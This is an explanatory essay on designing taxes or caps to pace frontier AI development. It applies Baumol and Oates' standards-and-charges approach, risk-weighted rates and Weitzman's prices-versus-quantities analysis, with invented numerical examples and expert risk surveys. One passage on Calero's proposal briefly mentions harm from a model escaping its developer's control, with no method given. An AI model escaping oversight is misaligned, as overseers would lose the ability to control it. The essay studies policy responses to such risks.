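# Setting an AI levy by target: standards and charges when the harm cannot be priced

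## Why an AI tax cannot simply be set equal to the harm

A corrective tax, such as a tax on tobacco or carbon emissions, is meant to make people do less of something harmful, with revenue as a by-product. The textbook rule is to charge for each unit of the activity an amount equal to the harm it does to other people. In 2026 American legislators and economists are debating taxes on artificial intelligence (AI), and a number of AI researchers think that the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. That possibility seems an obvious reason to consider a corrective tax on building such systems, but the textbook rule fails there, partly for reasons that economists had already run into with factory smoke.

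### Smoke at 50 cents and at 20

A corrective tax addresses a harm that economists call an externality. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, define it as an uncompensated cost that an activity imposes on third parties and that market prices do not reflect. A factory owner who pays for coal and wages, but not for the illness that the smoke causes nearby, produces more than would be worth producing if the owner also had to pay for that harm. The economist Arthur Pigou described this problem in 1920 and argued that a tax could correct it.

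A Pigouvian tax is a charge per unit equal to the marginal damage at the best achievable level of the activity. Marginal damage is the harm, in money, that one more unit of the activity does. If that figure is 20 cents, an owner who must pay 20 cents on each unit will make another one only if the gain from it exceeds 20 cents, and therefore exceeds the harm. Because the owner makes this comparison, the tax official does not need to know anything about the owner's costs, but must know the marginal damage.

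*The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) uses the example of a factory to show how awkward that requirement is. Each extra unit of the factory's output now causes 50 cents' worth of smoke damage. After the owner fitted smoke-control devices and made whatever other adjustments were worth making, an extra unit would cause only 20 cents' worth. The right tax is 20 cents. A tax of 50 cents would lead the factory to give up a unit that earned 40 cents to spare the neighbours 20 cents' worth of smoke damage.

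So the official needs to know what the damage would be if everybody had already responded well, which nobody can measure. The official could start at 50 cents, wait for the factory to adjust, measure the damage again, reset the tax and repeat, hoping to approach 20. Baumol and Oates doubted this would work. The sequence may not converge even in theory, and every round requires a new damage estimate. Even the first is hard to make, because too many activities affect too many people, and ill health and ugliness have no market price. Researchers had made a promising start on rivers, even putting some figures on lost recreation, but Baumol and Oates concluded about the Pigouvian cure in general that "we do not know how to determine the dosages".

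### What there is to tax in AI

A per-unit tax on AI needs a unit, and the usual candidate is compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run their models. Compute can be counted in chip-hours or in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal aimed at energy efficiency, lists FLOPs, data-centre electricity and carbon emissions as possible bases for a Pigouvian tax on AI.

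Frontier compute is the computing power of the developers with the most capable models. Some of it serves customers. The rest, called R&D compute, is used for experiments, generating data and training runs (the long computations that produce new models). Developers can also improve their models without more compute through algorithmic progress, which means finding better methods that produce a more capable model with the same computing power.

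Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier AI capabilities without stopping it. The idea has support inside the industry. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) recounts with some impatience that the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, called in 2026 for slower development of frontier models. A tax is one conceivable instrument for pacing, but the first difficulty is setting the tax rate.

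### Pricing a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk fits the definition of an externality well enough. Faivre and Cen list it among AI externalities because developers keep the gains from frontier models while the risk falls on everyone, including future generations. On measurement, they say only that capability, probability and expected harm are all "inherently speculative".

When a harm may never happen, the marginal damage of a training run is an expected value, equal to the probability of catastrophe that the run adds multiplied by the catastrophe's value in money. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the catastrophe is valued at $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year's world economic output. The tax would be $100 million on a run that adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and $1 trillion on a run that adds a one-in-a-hundred chance. A large developer could pay $100 million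 and carry on, but a $1 trillion tax would effectively ban the run. The $100 trillion figure is arbitrary and probably too low for the worst cases. Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each gives $8,000 trillion, which would multiply both taxes by eighty.

Insurers narrow this kind of range by looking at past losses. There are none for an AI catastrophe, and a tax that waited for the first one would come too late. Even for much smaller AI disasters, estimates still rely on forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050.

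That leaves judgement, and judgements differ widely. The same survey asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what their makers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is higher than the median expert's estimate for 2100 with rapid progress, even though Hubinger was judging a worse outcome over a shorter period. Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, and doubts that AI can keep improving itself without human direction.

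The estimates differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years. They seem far more pessimistic than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel partly because their study counted harm as catastrophic from about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than the panel's tenth of humanity.

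People disagree even when they answer the same question, so wording does not explain all the variation in estimates. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. A tax official using the mean would charge more than three times as much as one using the median, and it is not clear which of them would be right.

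Even if the experts agreed, their figures would measure the total risk from everyone's AI, while a Pigouvian tax must be based on the risk that one more training run adds. The Forecasting Research Institute survey comes closer because it compares two scenarios. Its median forecast for 2100 is eight percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. If a catastrophe is valued at $100 trillion, that difference is worth $8 trillion. The two scenarios may differ in more than speed, but even if speed explained the whole difference, the $8 trillion would be a price on the pace of the entire industry, and someone would still have to divide it among developers and runs.

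There is no natural way to divide the total risk among training runs, because what one run adds depends on what other developers do. If a rival is about to train an equally capable model anyway, the run may add almost nothing. It may add a lot if it frightens the rival into skipping safety tests. A run that a careful developer uses to find flaws in existing systems might lower the total. The panel of Saeri and colleagues estimated a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush AI systems out for strategic or economic advantage. That risk comes from how developers respond to one another, so an official could not find it by auditing any one of them.

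An estimate of the risk a run adds today, with developers racing, corresponds to the 50 cents. The tax should instead be based on the risk a run would add once every developer had taken the precautions worth taking, which corresponds to the 20 cents. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to make a similar comparison. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%, and competitive dynamics was not one of them. The count may exaggerate the improvement, since a small change in an estimate can move a risk across that line. Pragmatic mitigations are also not the best achievable ones. Still, these experts evidently expect the damage to depend heavily on how developers behave, which makes it hard to infer the right tax from present conditions.

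This does not mean the right tax is zero. On the invented numbers above, the tax on even a one-in-a-million run would be $100 million, and a government that does not know the rate could charge too little as easily as too much. Faivre and Cen note that where social costs vary from place to place, a uniform rate on some proxy may serve as a second-best approximation. For catastrophic risk, a government would first need some other way to set that rate.

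### What the AI taxes of 2026 are for

Most of the AI taxes now under discussion avoid this problem because their sponsors have other aims. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts the options into taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation, plus general tax reforms. The aims Ramzanali lists at the start are to raise revenue, make AI companies pay their fair share, make data centres bear the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check concentrated power; preventing catastrophe is not one of them.

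In *The future of tax policy*, written for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) start from the public finances. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, and AI may shrink that base by displacing workers. They judge five common proposals, including digital services taxes and taxes on robots and compute, by whether each falls on consumption, which they favour, or on productive investment, which they would leave alone for now. Compute taxes fail this test because they fall on investment. Korinek and Lockwood do not factor in the danger of the technology, so their verdict is of little use to someone who wants to slow AI down.

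The bills and campaign proposals have similar aims. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on data centres' energy use, and Senator Ron Wyden is interested in taxing technology companies to support workers who lose their jobs to AI, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, and spend the proceeds on people displaced by AI, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Virginia's legislature has already approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use.

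Faivre and Cen give catastrophic risk a little attention. They name three purposes for AI taxes (correcting harmful activity, redistributing costs and gains, and paying for oversight) and work through data centres and lost payroll taxes in detail. For the risks of very large models, they suggest taxes on excess or windfall profits, but concede that these do not price particular harms at the margin. This matters a great deal for pacing, because a developer that owes a share of its unusual profits pays the same whether they came from a reckless training run or a harmless product, and an extra run that earns nothing this year does not raise its tax.

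A levy for pacing AI also cannot simply take its rate from proposals meant to raise revenue. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, observe that a tax on AI has two conflicting effects, slowing AI and raising money. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. They add that the base of a compute tax also shrinks as algorithmic progress makes training more efficient. A finance ministry would want a rate that leaves most AI activity in place, which may well be too low for pacing.

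### Four positions

If nobody can calculate the Pigouvian rate, a government has four main options. It could follow Baumol and Oates, choose a target for something it can observe, and raise a charge until developers meet the target. It could instead cap the quantity by law, preferably together with other governments, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would take every relevant company and government. It could hold that experts can, after all, estimate the risk well enough to keep developers below a numerical limit. Or it could refuse any levy meant to slow AI because, as Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call, if you tax AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere".

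## The case for setting a target and adjusting the charge

Baumol and Oates concluded that nobody could calculate the Pigouvian rate, so they proposed a standards-and-charges approach instead. A government chooses a level of pollution it considers tolerable, imposes a uniform charge on emissions, and raises the charge until pollution falls to that level, without having to measure the damage. For AI, the target could be the growth of the frontier developers' R&D compute.

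### Steering by the river

Baumol and Oates suggested three possible standards: a limit on the sulphur dioxide in a city's air, a limit on the oxygen that decaying waste in a river uses up, and a noise level that residential streets should stay below 99% of the time. Evidence about people's health or the survival of fish would inform such limits. Baumol and Oates still called the limits "somewhat arbitrary" because in the end they express a decision-maker's own view of what a reasonable quality of life requires.

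After that, the official needs a way to measure the river's water quality and the power to change the charge. If the river is still too dirty after a year, the charge was too low, and the official raises it. This is trial and error, like the repeated damage estimates that Baumol and Oates had rejected, but the official can check the result of each trial by measuring the oxygen in the water. After a few rounds, the official also has a fair idea of how strongly polluters respond to the charge.

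Baumol and Oates pointed out that governments already managed whole economies this way. When inflation or unemployment is too high, the authorities adjust taxes, public spending or the supply of credit to bring it back into an acceptable range. They do so without an agreed figure for how much harm a percentage point of inflation does.

In an invented example of how this might work for AI, a government announces that frontier developers' combined R&D compute should grow by no more than 50% a year, and charges them $1 for each chip-hour they use for R&D. Compute grows by 90% in the first year, so the government doubles the charge to $2. Growth falls to 60%, the government raises the charge to $2.50, and growth settles at 50%. No one has to put a dollar value on a catastrophe or estimate its probability to set the charge.

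Somebody does have to defend the 50% target, and it is hard to see how they could do that without mentioning the risk. Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, offers one possible basis, which is that capabilities should grow slowly enough for tests to catch dangerous ones as they emerge. Turning that into a percentage would take judgement, but much of it would be about how long testing takes, which is easier to judge than the odds of extinction.

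Baumol and Oates expected governments to revise the standard as well as the charge. If polluters met the first standard at surprisingly little cost, the community might want a stricter one. The charge shows what a further cut would cost, because polluters who face a charge of $2.50 a unit cut until removing one more unit would cost them $2.50. In the AI example, the last chip-hour that developers gave up was therefore worth about $2.50 to them. Legislators can ask whether that chip-hour would have done more than $2.50 of expected harm, which is easier to answer than how much harm it would have done. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% may both answer yes. According to a footnote in the 1971 paper, a government that tightened the standard whenever the marginal benefits exceeded the marginal costs, and judged this accurately, would reach Pigou's optimum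 after all, provided there is only one.

Every change in the charge imposes costs on firms, because they have to rework their operations. Baumol and Oates thought governments should at least warn firms that rates would change, so that they could build flexibility into their plants, and noted that this flexibility also costs money. AI developers would want the same warning, because they commit to data centres long before they use them. But they can adapt more easily than a steelworks can, because the same chip can run experiments one day and serve customers the next.

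Adjusting the charge to meet a target also avoids a problem with Pigouvian taxes on AI that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) raise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. People hold different beliefs about the risks, and a regulator cannot observe what developers expect. With a target, the regulator only has to observe how much compute developers use, but learns nothing about the danger from doing so. Guerreiro and colleagues would have the regulator either release a system immediately or first test it in a sandbox, under controlled conditions, and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Such trials could give a government grounds for revising its target.

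### Why a uniform charge is the cheapest way to hit the target

The idea of combining standards with charges is a little older than the 1971 paper. In his history of these policies, *Efficiency Without Optimality*, Berta (2020) traces it to the economist Allen Kneese, who suggested it in 1964 and again with Blair Bower in 1968. At the time, legislators preferred to tell polluters what to do, while economists recommended optimal taxes that nobody could calculate. Kneese and Bower worked from cases such as the Delaware estuary, where they thought standards and taxes together could reduce pollution at half the cost of traditional regulation. Baumol and Oates were the first to prove formally that a uniform charge reaches a given target at the lowest total cost.

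Their example is a city that wants to halve its sulphur dioxide emissions. The obvious rule, that every factory halve its emissions, wastes money if the next unit of reduction costs factory A a tenth of what it costs factory B. The city would save money by having A cut more and B less, but a regulator would need to know every factory's costs to assign the right quotas.

A uniform charge produces the right quotas without that knowledge. Each firm keeps cutting as long as one more unit costs less to cut than the charge, and stops when its marginal cost equals the charge. Since all the firms face the same charge, they all stop at the same marginal cost. Moving part of the cut from one firm to another would then raise the second firm's costs by at least as much as it lowered the first's.

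The algebra is short. Suppose that firm i starts with e_i units and cuts x_i of them at a cost of C_i(x_i), and that the charge is t per remaining unit. The firm's total bill is C_i(x_i) + t(e_i − x_i). Since the firm chooses x_i to make this bill as small as possible, any other cut y_i would leave it with a bill at least as large:

C_i(x_i) + t(e_i − x_i) ≤ C_i(y_i) + t(e_i − y_i)

Now add up these inequalities over all the firms. If the alternative cuts come to the same total as the original ones, the charge payments are equal on both sides and cancel out:

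sum of C_i(x_i) ≤ sum of C_i(y_i)

So no other way of dividing the same total cut among firms costs less. Baumol and Oates prove this with calculus and also show that the charge equals the "shadow price" of the limit, the amount that firms together would save if the government relaxed the limit by one unit.

An example with two invented AI developers, A and B, shows the size of the saving. Each has 100 units of R&D compute, and the target requires them to cut 60 units between them. A's marginal cost after cutting a units is a, so its tenth unit costs about 10 and its fiftieth about 50. B finds cutting harder, and its marginal cost after cutting b units is 5b. At a charge of 30 per unit, A cuts 30 units and B cuts 6, because 5 × 6 = 30. The total cut is only 36 units, so the official raises the charge.

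| Charge per unit | Cut by A | Cut by B | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| 40 | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The official arrives at a charge of 50 without knowing either developer's costs. The cost of each developer's cuts is the area under its marginal cost line, a²/2 for A and 5b²/2 for B. At this charge, A's cuts cost 1,250 and B's cost 250, for a total of 1,500. If the government had instead ordered each developer to cut 30 units, A's cuts would have cost 450 and B's 2,250, for a total of 2,700. Shifting one unit of the cuts made under the charge from either developer to the other would raise the total to 1,503.

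The developers also pay 50 on each of the 140 units they keep, or 7,000 in all. Economists leave this out of the cost because the government receives the money and can spend it on something else. Developers would still count it, since in this example the payments are more than four times the cost of the cuts.

Baumol and Oates stress that the proof holds for firms that pursue goals other than maximum profit, such as growth, sales or market share, provided they produce their chosen output as cheaply as they can. This helps the proof apply to AI, where a developer may care more about reaching the next capability first than about this year's profit. The proof also requires that no firm can influence the prices of its inputs or the charge itself, which is doubtful for a handful of companies that buy a large share of the world's AI chips.

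The theorem also holds the firms' final output fixed, which suits smoke better than compute. A factory can often make the same goods with less smoke by fitting a filter or recycling its waste, but a developer with less R&D compute will mostly make less progress, which is the purpose of pacing. The "cost" in the example therefore has to include the value that developers put on the progress they give up. In a race, that value is a poor guide to what society loses, because part of what the leader gains by being first is a loss to its rivals. A uniform charge still minimises the developers' combined cost as they reckon it, but this is a weaker argument for the charge than it was for smoke.

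### When to use a blunt instrument

Baumol and Oates called a standard of this sort a "blunt instrument" and wanted governments to use it sparingly, since a government that sets a standard because it does not know the damage cannot be sure what the standard will achieve.

They explained when this approach was safe to use by plotting society's net benefit against the level of the harmful activity. If net benefit falls steeply as the activity grows, over most of the range that matters, then almost any cut is an improvement, even one of the wrong size. If the curve rises before it falls, a cut can overshoot and leave society worse off. If it is nearly flat, the gain may be too small to justify setting up a new tax.

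In practice they looked for evidence that the harm was large and unambiguous, and that firms could reduce the activity without huge expense. They thought pollution met both conditions. Research increasingly tied it to ill health, and experience with rivers suggested that plants could often recycle their waste at "surprisingly modest cost". They wrote that rejecting standards merely for not being optimal would be "a kind of perverse perfectionism".

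Frontier AI has an obvious problem with the first of these tests. Its benefits are large, so the curve must rise somewhere, but people disagree about whether the present pace is already on the falling part. If the extra risk that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts saw in rapid progress is mostly due to speed, the curve falls steeply. But those experts could only forecast that risk, whereas by 1971 people had been breathing sulphur dioxide for generations and knew from experience that it was unpleasant.

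It is also unclear whether the curve falls steadily. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance, where safety may become more expensive as performance improves. Whether cheaper compute makes them safer or less safe depends on how fast that expense grows. A charge makes compute more expensive, so under some conditions it would reduce safety. Calero adds that time spent close to a dangerous capability is valuable only if people use it to prepare. Otherwise it mainly gives thieves longer to steal a model and lets the capability spread to more developers, which could leave the world worse off than if it had moved on.

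These complications do not rule out a target, since Baumol and Oates asked only that the curve fall over most of the range. But the complications do make the size of the cut matter more. A government could be badly wrong about its target for smoke and still do good, whereas a mild AI slowdown that nobody uses to prepare might do harm where a longer one would do good.

The prospects are better on the cost of reductions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, points out that developers can use the compute they withdraw from R&D to serve customers, which earns revenue, or to do safety research. A factory that runs its furnace less has no comparable second use for it. A moderate cut in R&D compute might therefore be fairly cheap for developers in the short run.

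How much everyone else would lose is harder to judge. Faivre and Cen warn that an AI tax could weaken one of the main drivers of future economic growth. PYMNTS, a news site about payments, reports a similar objection from the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who points out that making all computing power more expensive would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. That is a strong argument against taxing all compute. A charge on the R&D compute of a few frontier developers would not apply to most of those users, although they would have to wait longer for better models. How much they would lose from a year's wait is very uncertain.

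On the whole, frontier AI meets these conditions only for someone who already gives considerable weight to the experts' warnings. The accusation of perverse perfectionism does not work against a sceptic, because Baumol and Oates aimed it at people who agreed that the smoke was harmful but objected to the method.

Sparing use might mean waiting for stronger evidence before charging anything. Calero, who is unsure that a slowdown will ever be desirable, argues that a government will meet less political resistance if it starts early with a weak measure, which it can tighten later. But Calero also argues that a government with the power to slow AI may use that power when another tool would be better. A middle course would be to build the meter and start with a charge at or near zero.

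### What has been proposed for AI

No published AI proposal appears to combine a stated target for an observable quantity, a charge on developers, and a rule for adjusting the charge until developers meet the target. Several contain some of these elements.

Faivre and Cen conclude that any AI tax would have to be "iteratively adjusted", but they do not name a target to adjust it towards. For a hackathon in 2023, Sammet and Wale designed a tax on training data to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in every area. Their fee is proportional to the amount of training data multiplied by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If the rate were set so that the fee for the model behind the original ChatGPT was $1 billion, the fee for a small model that detects skin cancer would be 73 cents. Sammet and Wale want the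 rate "continuously adjusted" so that advances towards AGI remain "sufficiently taxed", but they also do not say how to determine what is sufficient.

In Congress, the nearest match is Representative Greg Casar's bill. According to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Fortune*, it would put an excise tax on major AI companies and raise the rate automatically if unemployment climbs. Casar argues for measuring both the tokens (units of text) that a company's models process and the computing power behind them, so that companies cannot avoid the tax by manipulating the token count. A tax rate that moves automatically with a public statistic is much of what Baumol and Oates had in mind. But unemployment depends on many things besides AI, and the tax is meant to pay for new jobs in areas such as housing construction. A developer could double its R&D compute every few months without raising the rate, as long as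 unemployment did not climb.

The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting requirements on how developers use their compute, instead of adjusting a charge. The government would require developers to devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that they publish. Auditors would measure the capabilities of developers' best models, including unreleased ones, and the government would adjust the percentages in response.

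Calero's June 2026 essay comes closest. It proposes three restrictions on developers' R&D compute. A hard cap would limit the total that any one company may use in a year. Just below the cap, companies would pay a progressive tax, which would start at a threshold high enough to spare small companies and charge more for each additional unit. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one very large model. Calero wants all three to be adjustable by a central body, by automatic triggers or along a path announced in advance. A company that showed it could manage faster progress safely would get a higher cap.

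Calero targets R&D compute because most algorithmic progress comes from it. By one estimate, which covers one company in one year, final training runs use only about a tenth of that compute, so a limit on training runs alone would leave developers free to use the rest to look for better methods.

The choice between a cap and a tax depends on how Calero expects the harm to grow. Some harms, such as those from a model that escapes its developer's control or helps someone build a weapon, could arrive suddenly once capabilities pass a certain point. Calero prefers a cap for these, because the aim is to stay below that point and it would be very hard to find a tax rate that reliably kept developers there. Other harms grow smoothly as progress speeds up, because society has less time to adapt. A tax works well enough for these, and it lets the most valuable uses of compute continue while developers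 give up the less valuable ones.

The most developed proposal for an adjustable AI tax comes from an author who relies on a different instrument to prevent catastrophe, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to use an adjustable charge for that purpose. Trial and error is a reasonable way to clean up a river because a charge that is too low for a year means one more year of dirty water. If the first charge on R&D compute is too low, there may be no chance to correct it. Berta records that by 1979 Baumol and Oates themselves had come to accept that direct controls could be preferable in specific circumstances. A government could reduce the danger by starting with a charge that was probably too high and then lowering it, although developers would bear the cost of the error.

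Calero's tax would need only small changes to become a full standards-and-charges scheme. The government would have to publish a target growth rate for R&D compute that kept developers below the cap, then scale the whole tax schedule up or down until developers met the target. The cap would remain in case the charge did not slow growth enough.

### When one unit is more dangerous than another

The least-cost theorem concerns the cost of cutting a total, so it is useful only if the total is what matters. That is roughly true of sulphur dioxide in a city, and truer of carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. The Institute for Law & AI, in a commentary that favours legal liability over taxes, observes that the contribution of a particular action by an AI developer is far less transparent than that of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

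Lester, commenting on Sammet and Wale's proposal, puts the objection more sharply. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so it makes sense to charge them all the same rate. But the first company to train a model more capable than any before it creates a serious new risk for everyone, while companies that later train similar models add less. Once the stronger model exists, a billion-dollar charge on models that only match an older one would hardly affect the risk of extinction. Calero objects to tradable permits on related grounds, since a FLOP that a frontier developer uses for R&D is not equal in harm to one that a start-up uses.

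Suppose that in the earlier example of two developers, B, which finds cutting harder, is also the leader, and each unit of its compute adds five times as much risk as a unit of A's. At the uniform charge of 50, A cuts 50 units and B cuts 10. Counting the risk from one unit of A's compute as 1, this reduces risk by 50 + 5 × 10 = 100. The order for each to cut 30 units, which looked wasteful before, reduces risk by 30 + 5 × 30 = 180.

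The official would have to raise a uniform charge to 90 to get a reduction of 180. A would then give up 90 of its 100 units and B only 18, at a total cost of 4,860. Equal cuts would achieve the same reduction for 2,700. The uniform charge does badly here because most of the cuts fall on the owner who values compute least, while the owner who values it most may well be the one closest to something dangerous. Calero concedes in a footnote that taxes lose one of their attractions if the developers most willing to pay are also the riskiest.

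One reply is to charge higher rates at larger scale. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Mowshowitz (2023) recommended a tax on training runs that rises more than proportionally with the model's size, compute and data, arguing that the greatest danger lies in training that scales too far. Calero's progressive tax has a similar shape. Lester suggested a levy on any model with at least 30% as many parameters as the best existing one. The levy would rise the further a model exceeded that threshold.

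In the example, the right rates are 30 for A and 150 for B, and each developer then cuts 30 units. Because the rates are proportional to the two risks, both developers end up with the same marginal cost per unit of risk. The theorem therefore holds again in a modified form, in that no other division of the cuts would reduce risk by 180 at a lower cost.

Baumol and Oates allowed for something like this. In their river example, the charge per gallon depends on how much oxygen the waste uses up, so a factory with filthy waste pays more per gallon than one with nearly clean waste. The charge is uniform in that everyone faces the same schedule. The measure was imperfect, because some industrial poisons do not decay and so use no oxygen, which means a factory could discharge them cheaply. But a chemist could at least measure oxygen use, while nobody has a comparable test for how much danger a unit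 of compute adds.

The official would have to supply the factor of five by judgement. This is less than Pigou required, since the official needs only a ratio, not the money value of a catastrophe. A government could fix the ratios and move all the rates together until developers met the target. But the ratio is still a judgement about harm, which the approach was supposed to make unnecessary, and a mistake is expensive. If B's compute is no more dangerous than A's, the rates of 30 and 150 cut 60 units at a cost of 2,700, while a uniform charge would have achieved the same cut for 1,500.

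Adjusting the charge would not reveal the mistake either. Total compute falls by 60 units under both sets of rates, so an official who watches only the total will conclude that the policy is working. But if B is five times as dangerous, risk falls by 100 in one case and 180 in the other. Trial and error can correct the general level of the charge, but the official would need separate evidence about risk to correct the ratios between the rates.

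Scale is also an imperfect sign of danger. A large company may be behind a smaller one that has found a better algorithm, and would then pay the higher rate for less dangerous work. Lester's version comes closer to charging companies for being ahead, since the threshold moves with the best existing model, but it still measures the lead by parameter count.

Steeply rising rates also have practical drawbacks. Sammet and Wale considered such rates and decided against them. In their example, experts think AGI requires a model of a certain size, the fee for that size is set at a prohibitive $1 trillion, and somebody then achieves AGI with half as many parameters. A fee proportional to size would fall to $500 billion and still be prohibitive, but under a steep enough schedule it could fall to $1 million, which any serious developer could pay. Rising rates also reward anyone who can split a large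 activity into smaller ones. A developer might feed its data to a model in small batches and pay the low rate on each, or divide its research among several companies. Calero expects limits on individual companies to lead to the second kind of evasion and would respond by treating related companies as one.

A moderately rising schedule still seems better than a flat charge if the leaders are much more dangerous than the rest, because even a rough ratio of two or three would move some of the cuts towards them. But the case for any charge weakens as the number of developers shrinks. A uniform charge appealed to Baumol and Oates largely because no regulator could learn the costs of every polluter in a city. Lester guessed that fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of winning the race to AGI at any one time, and an official can get to know five companies quite well. With so few companies,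 Lester thought it more feasible to require formal permission from an international body before anyone trained a model beyond a certain power.

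## The case for capping the quantity directly

In the example of the two AI developers, the official tried charges of 30 and 40 before arriving at 50. During both trials the developers used more R&D compute than the target of 140 units. A cap of 140 would have held them to the target from the first day. How much this matters depends on how much harm the excess compute does in the meantime and whether anyone can repair it.

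A cap can avoid the waste of equal cuts. The government could issue permits for 140 units and let the developers trade them. The permit price would settle at 50, and A would cut 50 units and B 10, as under the charge. Cropper and Oates (1992), in *Environmental Economics*, a survey of the field, explain that a regulator with perfect knowledge would get the same result from tradable permits as from a tax.

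Trading requires a market, though, and an industry may have too few firms to sustain one, as Christiansen and Smith (2013) point out in *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty*. A leading AI developer might refuse to sell permits to its closest rival at any price. Someone must also allocate the permits. According to *AI Cap-and-Trade*, some emissions schemes give each company permits for a fraction of its past emissions. The same rule for R&D compute would favour the developers that had used the most.

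### When damage turns steep

By the early 1970s most Western economists leaned towards charges, though Martin Weitzman thought they had little theoretical reason to. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman 1974) begins with a regulator who knows every cost and benefit. That regulator can get the same result by ordering the right quantity or by setting the price that leads to it. The choice matters only when the regulator is unsure what cuts will cost. The regulator then knows the quantity but not the cost under a cap, while under a charge firms stop cutting at a known marginal cost, but nobody knows beforehand how much they will cut.

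Applied to a cut in R&D compute, Weitzman's formula is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here Δ is the expected net benefit of a charge minus that of a cap, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost. C″ is the slope of the marginal cost of cutting, and B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit, which is negative because each further cut does less good than the last. Everything else in the formula is positive, so a charge is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and a cap is better if marginal benefit is steeper.

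Suppose each unit costs α more to cut than the government expected. Firms facing a charge then cut α/C″ fewer units than planned. If every cut brought the same benefit, society would gain α²/2C″ from avoiding those expensive cuts. But each further cut that firms skip would have brought more benefit than the last, which reduces the gain by |B″|α²/2C″². The formula is the average of the first amount minus the second.

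In an invented example, developers use 200 units of R&D compute and the government wants them to cut 60. It expects the marginal cost after q units of cuts to be q, but the true figure is either 20 higher or 20 lower, with equal probability. A charge of 60 per unit achieves the 60-unit cut only on average, because developers cut 40 units if costs are higher than expected and 80 if they are lower. The table compares this charge with a cap that holds use at 140 units, under three assumptions about harm.

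| Harm from one more unit of compute | Charge minus cap, cuts expensive | Charge minus cap, cuts cheap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | +200 | +200 | +200 |
| 60 at the target, rising by 3 per unit | −400 | −400 | −400 |
| 60 up to 140 units, 200 beyond | −2,600 | +200 | −1,200 |

In the last row, damage rises steeply past a threshold. When cuts are expensive, developers use 20 units beyond it, which saves them 1,400 and does 4,000 of harm. Weitzman's formula assumes curves that are roughly straight near the target, so it does not give the exact figure for a sudden jump, but the same conclusion holds. Weitzman's own extreme case was a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would draw the cheapest providers, but it might attract too few, with disastrous results.

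A charge of 80 would keep developers within 140 units in both cases, and on these numbers would do exactly as well as the cap. When cuts were cheap, developers would cut 40 units more than necessary, but the extra cuts would cost only as much as the harm they avoided. The government could choose 80, however, only because it knew its error would never exceed 20. With frontier AI, the error could be much larger, because a new research method could make a chip-hour several times as valuable to a developer within months.

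Such a jump would probably also make each chip-hour more dangerous, which strengthens the case for a cap. Weitzman showed in a footnote that charges do worse when marginal cost and marginal benefit rise together. Suppose the harm per unit does not depend on the quantity, as in the first row, but is 90 when cuts are expensive and 30 when they are cheap. The charge then loses 400 on average instead of gaining 200, because developers use the most compute when each unit does the most harm.

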